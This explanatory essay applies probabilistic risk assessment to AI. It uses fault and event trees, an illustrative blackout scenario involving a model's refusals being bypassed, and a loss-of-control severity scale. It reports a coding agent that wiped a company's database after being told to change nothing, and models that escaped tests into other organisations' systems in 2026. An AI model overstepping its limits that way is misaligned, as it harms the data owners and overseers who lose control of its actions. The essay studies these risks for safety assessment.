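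The definition of a catastrophe also covers events of very different severity. If we value a life at an illustrative $10 million, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. Some experts who gave high percentages may have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

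For long-lived risks, the five-year horizon is a bigger limitation. If someone releases a dangerous model in August 2030, the estimates cover only its first month. At a constant rate, a 21.5% chance over five years would become 62% over 20 years, but the study gives no reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

Slow harms may also have received too little weight. Overreliance on AI came eighth of the 24 risks when experts chose those that concerned them most, but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may more easily picture an attack reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change doing so.

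### Fault trees and event trees

The experts in the Delphi study had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in one step. PRA divides the question into smaller ones, some of which can be answered from existing records. The method became widely known through the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the study. There had been too few serious accidents for his team to calculate a rate, but engineers had records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed.

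An event tree works forwards from a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor. Is there still electricity? If so, does the emergency cooling start? If it doesn't, does the building around the reactor hold the radioactive material in? Each question splits the tree into branches, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that outcome.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose, for illustration, that emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps break down or if their shared power supply does. Each pump has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the power supply has a 0.1% chance. Both pumps fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Including power supply failure raises the total to about 0.0011. The power supply therefore accounts for about 90% of the risk, and adding a third pump would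 reduce the total only slightly.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis found the method sound but concluded that the team's study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The study had been more useful for identifying what to fix than for estimating how often accidents would happen. Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) pointed out that it had already drawn attention to small leaks and human error while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks.

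### The adaptation to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for developers, outside evaluators and regulators. It favors breadth over precision, on the grounds that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors begin identifying hazards by going through a list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and consider what new harm would become possible. They look for harm both when the system fails at its task, as when it gives wrong medical advice, and when it succeeds, as when it writes convincing fraud letters. Some of the worst cases combine the two, such as an agent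 that plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

They then trace pathways from each hazard to a harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. The workbook lists ways harm can grow from one step to the next. In one example, a diagnostic system is slightly biased against a group of patients. The small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar models, and medical practice adapts to rely on them. The method can therefore represent harms that accumulate as well as sudden accidents.

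Assessors give each pathway a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Severity ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic, based on deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other factors. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because an exact figure would imply knowledge that nobody has. The likelihood applies to a period that the assessors state at the start, so a hazard that lasts 30 years may look minor if they choose a two-year period.

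The workbook converts each pair of severity and probability levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, using a matrix similar in principle to the one in MIL-STD-882E. Its report card shows the highest risk level in each group of hazards, because an average could hide a severe risk among many mild ones. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate they can justify.

Taking the maximum can understate risks that accumulate. One pathway with a 5% chance of serious harm gets the same headline result as 20 such pathways, although the chance of serious harm from at least one of 20 independent pathways is 64%. A second table counts the pathways at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

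Assessors record their evidence, assumptions and possible biases throughout, and note which assumptions would change the result most if they were wrong. This may be the most useful part of the method, because it lets critics dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

The method has not been validated. At publication, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests. Risk assessment specialists who had reviewed it liked how it breaks scenarios into steps but wanted exercises to train assessors in making estimates. Their review can't show whether two teams would reach similar results for the same system, or whether those results would match what later happens. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the first question to future studies.

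### One pathway in numbers

Suppose an assessor wants to know how likely it is that a group will use a certain open-weight model to cause a long regional blackout. All the figures are illustrative:

- Groups make 0.5 serious attempts a year, or one every two years.
- The chance that a group gets past the model's refusals is 0.9.
- With the model's help, the chance that it gets into the grid's control system is 0.05.
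- The chance that the grid's operators then fail to stop it in time is 0.1.

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00225 blackouts a year

That gives about a 2.2% chance of at least one blackout in ten years. The event tree also shows how the other attempts end.

| How the attempt ends | Expected number per year |
|---|---|
| The model's refusals hold | 0.05 |
| The model helps, but the group can't get in | 0.4275 |
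| The group gets in, but the operators stop it | 0.02025 |
| Long blackout | 0.00225 |

For every blackout, the tree predicts nine near misses, in which operators stop an intruder just in time. Assessors can use these near misses to check their figures without waiting for a disaster. The tree predicts about 0.04 near misses in the first two years, so if three occurred in that time, assessors would know that something in the tree was badly wrong.

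The tree also helps compare safeguards. To halve the risk, the developer would have to get the model's refusals to stop 55% of attempts instead of 10%. Grid operators could also halve it by stopping 95% of intruders instead of 90%, and they could do this after the model's release.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for a model that people keep improving. If the rate doubles every two years, the expected number of blackouts over ten years is:

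2 × 0.00225 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) ≈ 0.14

The ten-year chance is then about 13%, or six times as high, if the rate jumps at the end of each two-year period. If the rate rises smoothly, the chance is about 18%. In the AI workbook, this increase would move the scenario into the highest likelihood band.

### Grading a loss of control

The blackout example involves people misusing a model. Researchers also worry about AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop, but they disagree about what counts as losing control. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, people have lost control if they can't reliably direct a model. The *International AI Safety Report* counts it as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cite a coding agent that wiped a company's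 database after being told to change nothing. That incident could meet the EU's definition but not the report's.

One proposal uses a scale with two dimensions, severity and persistence, instead of a single definition. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. A persistent event is not necessarily irreversible, because stopping a harmful process, such as an epidemic, is different from undoing the harm it has done.

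| Degree | Description | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Costs less than about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Costs more than that, short of an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction | An existential catastrophe |

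Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary by adjusting a $1 billion US government threshold for inflation. The threshold dates from 2011, when the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies defined which events were serious enough to matter to the whole nation. A cyberattack on data qualified at $1 billion, and a flood or an earthquake qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses.

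Of the proposals for classifying AI risks described so far, Stix and colleagues' comes closest to treating duration as its own dimension, but it doesn't measure persistence separately from severity. They found 40 scenarios of lost control in the literature, 12 of which were detailed enough to estimate the damage in dollars, and used the same estimate to score both severity and persistence. Suppose one AI system does $10 billion of damage in a day before engineers stop it, while another does $100 million of damage a year for a century because nobody can find all its copies. On Stix and colleagues' graph, both would score 68 out of 100 for severity and 68 for persistence.

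According to the paper, the two dimensions can differ but roughly coincide in the 12 scenarios. They may differ early in a long-lived event. A system that had copied itself to thousands of private computers but had not yet caused much damage would count as a deviation, even if removing it was almost impossible. An estimate of how long it would take to contain the system, in days or years, would show the difference.

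The scale also leaves out the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because its outcome is too uncertain for the harm to be estimated. The scale grades events but doesn't estimate their likelihood, so an assessor would still need PRA or a similar method.

### Few events to count

Critics of PRA for AI can argue that its inputs are guesses. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this but reply that engineers developed PRA for events too rare to count, and that breaking a scenario into steps makes some of it measurable. In the blackout example, testers can measure how often a model's refusals hold, and exercises can show how often operators stop an intruder, but the number of future attempts remains a guess.

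To see how much the guesses matter, suppose the refusal figure is right but each of the other three could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is typically a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. Assuming a constant rate, the ten-year chance of a blackout then lies between about 0.3% and 14%. If all three figures are too low by a factor of three, perhaps because the same optimistic assessor chose them, the combined error is a factor of 27 and the chance is 46%.

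A range of 0.3% to 14% is too wide to show whether a model meets a 1% limit. It may still be precise enough to decide which of two very different risks to deal with first.

### Branches that nobody drew

A tree contains only the pathways that the people who built it imagined, and any pathway they miss counts as having zero probability. Wisakanto and colleagues reply that a systematic search finds more than testing familiar dangers does. Working backwards from a harm can reveal causes that nobody would find by starting from the model. They also recommend a generous margin for risks that nobody has foreseen.

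The search for risk pathways may well improve on current practice, but nobody can calculate the right margin for the pathways it misses, since the size of that margin depends on what they are. A low total from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high total is of danger. If the known pathways alone exceed the limit, finding more can only strengthen the case against release.

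### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if one failure makes another more likely. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to some cable insulation. The fire disabled several safety systems at once, although each had seemed to be a backup for the others.

In the blackout example, the last two steps both depend on the group's skill. Suppose that 10% of groups are experts, who have a 41% chance of getting into the grid and a 55% chance of evading the operators once inside. For the other groups, the chances are 1% and 5%. The averages are still 5% and 10%, as in the original tree. But the groups that get in are mostly experts, so the chance that a group both gets in and evades the operators rises from 0.5% to 2.3%. The ten-year chance of a blackout then rises from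 2.2% to 9.8%.

PRA can handle this if assessors estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, as Wisakanto and colleagues instruct. Here they would use the 46% chance that operators fail against the groups that actually get in. For more complicated cases, they can use a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on others. These methods work for connections that the assessors know about, but the candle would have been hard to foresee.

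### Attackers who change their plans

Attackers, unlike equipment failures, adapt to defences, so an event tree with fixed probabilities can overstate how much a defence reduces risk. Suppose half of all groups attack power grids, half attack water companies, and both have the same chance of success. If the grids become impossible to break into, the event tree shows the risk falling by half. But if the groups that targeted grids all switch to water companies, the risk stays the same.

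In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council objected to the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism because it assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The committee wanted models in which terrorists observe the defences and choose accordingly. AI systems can pose the same problem, since an agent may find a route to its goal that its designers never considered.

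Proponents of PRA can include attackers' choices in the tree by assuming that attackers pick their best route after each change in the defences. Tests in which experts try to break a system also help to find these routes. This approach is reasonable when attackers have a few known alternatives. But an assessor can't list all the alternatives for a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses, and should be wary of claiming that closing one path has reduced total risk.

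### When an estimate expires

A risk estimate describes a particular system with particular tools at a particular time. The experts in the Delphi study gave their final answers in November 2025, seven months before the results came out, and Saeri and colleagues call these answers a snapshot of a rapidly changing field.

The usual advice is to keep updating an assessment. Nuclear plant operators update theirs when they change equipment or learn from an accident elsewhere. The AI workbook records the date, the system version and the most important assumptions, so later assessors can see which assumptions no longer hold.

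An assessor could also give each estimate an expiry date. Suppose a regulator would accept the model in the blackout example as long as the rate stayed below 0.01 a year. Starting from 0.00225, a rate that doubles every two years reaches that limit after 4.3 years, while one that doubles every six months reaches it after about 13 months. If the assessor doesn't know which doubling time is right, they can set the review before the earlier date.

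A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model when the risk estimate expires, so the estimate made before release should cover the whole period in which people might use the model and allow for a rising rate. In the example, the developer should base its decision on the 13%, not the 2.2%.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Assessors no longer have to argue that a model could get out of a test and into other organisations' systems, because Anthropic disclosed three such break-ins in July 2026.

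Calculating a rate from the incidents also requires the number of tests in which a similar break-in could have happened. Three break-ins in 1,000 tests would be far more worrying than three in 100,000. Even if the number of tests were known, a count of three would be compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 break-ins. The uncertainty is larger still because all three happened during misconfigured tests and may not be independent. Once the developer corrects the configuration, the old rate no longer applies.

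In 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a warning that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. The warning supports a high probability for a different step, getting past a model's refusals, but without a count of failed attempts it can't distinguish 0.9 from 0.5.

The break-ins are more informative about duration. At least three months passed between the earliest one and the public disclosure, so an assessor should not assume that outsiders will hear of such an event within days. The break-ins would probably count as deviations on the loss-of-control scale, since nothing suggests losses near $1.4 billion. Developers could make future incidents more useful as data by publishing how many tests they ran, how many near misses they found and how long each problem went unnoticed.
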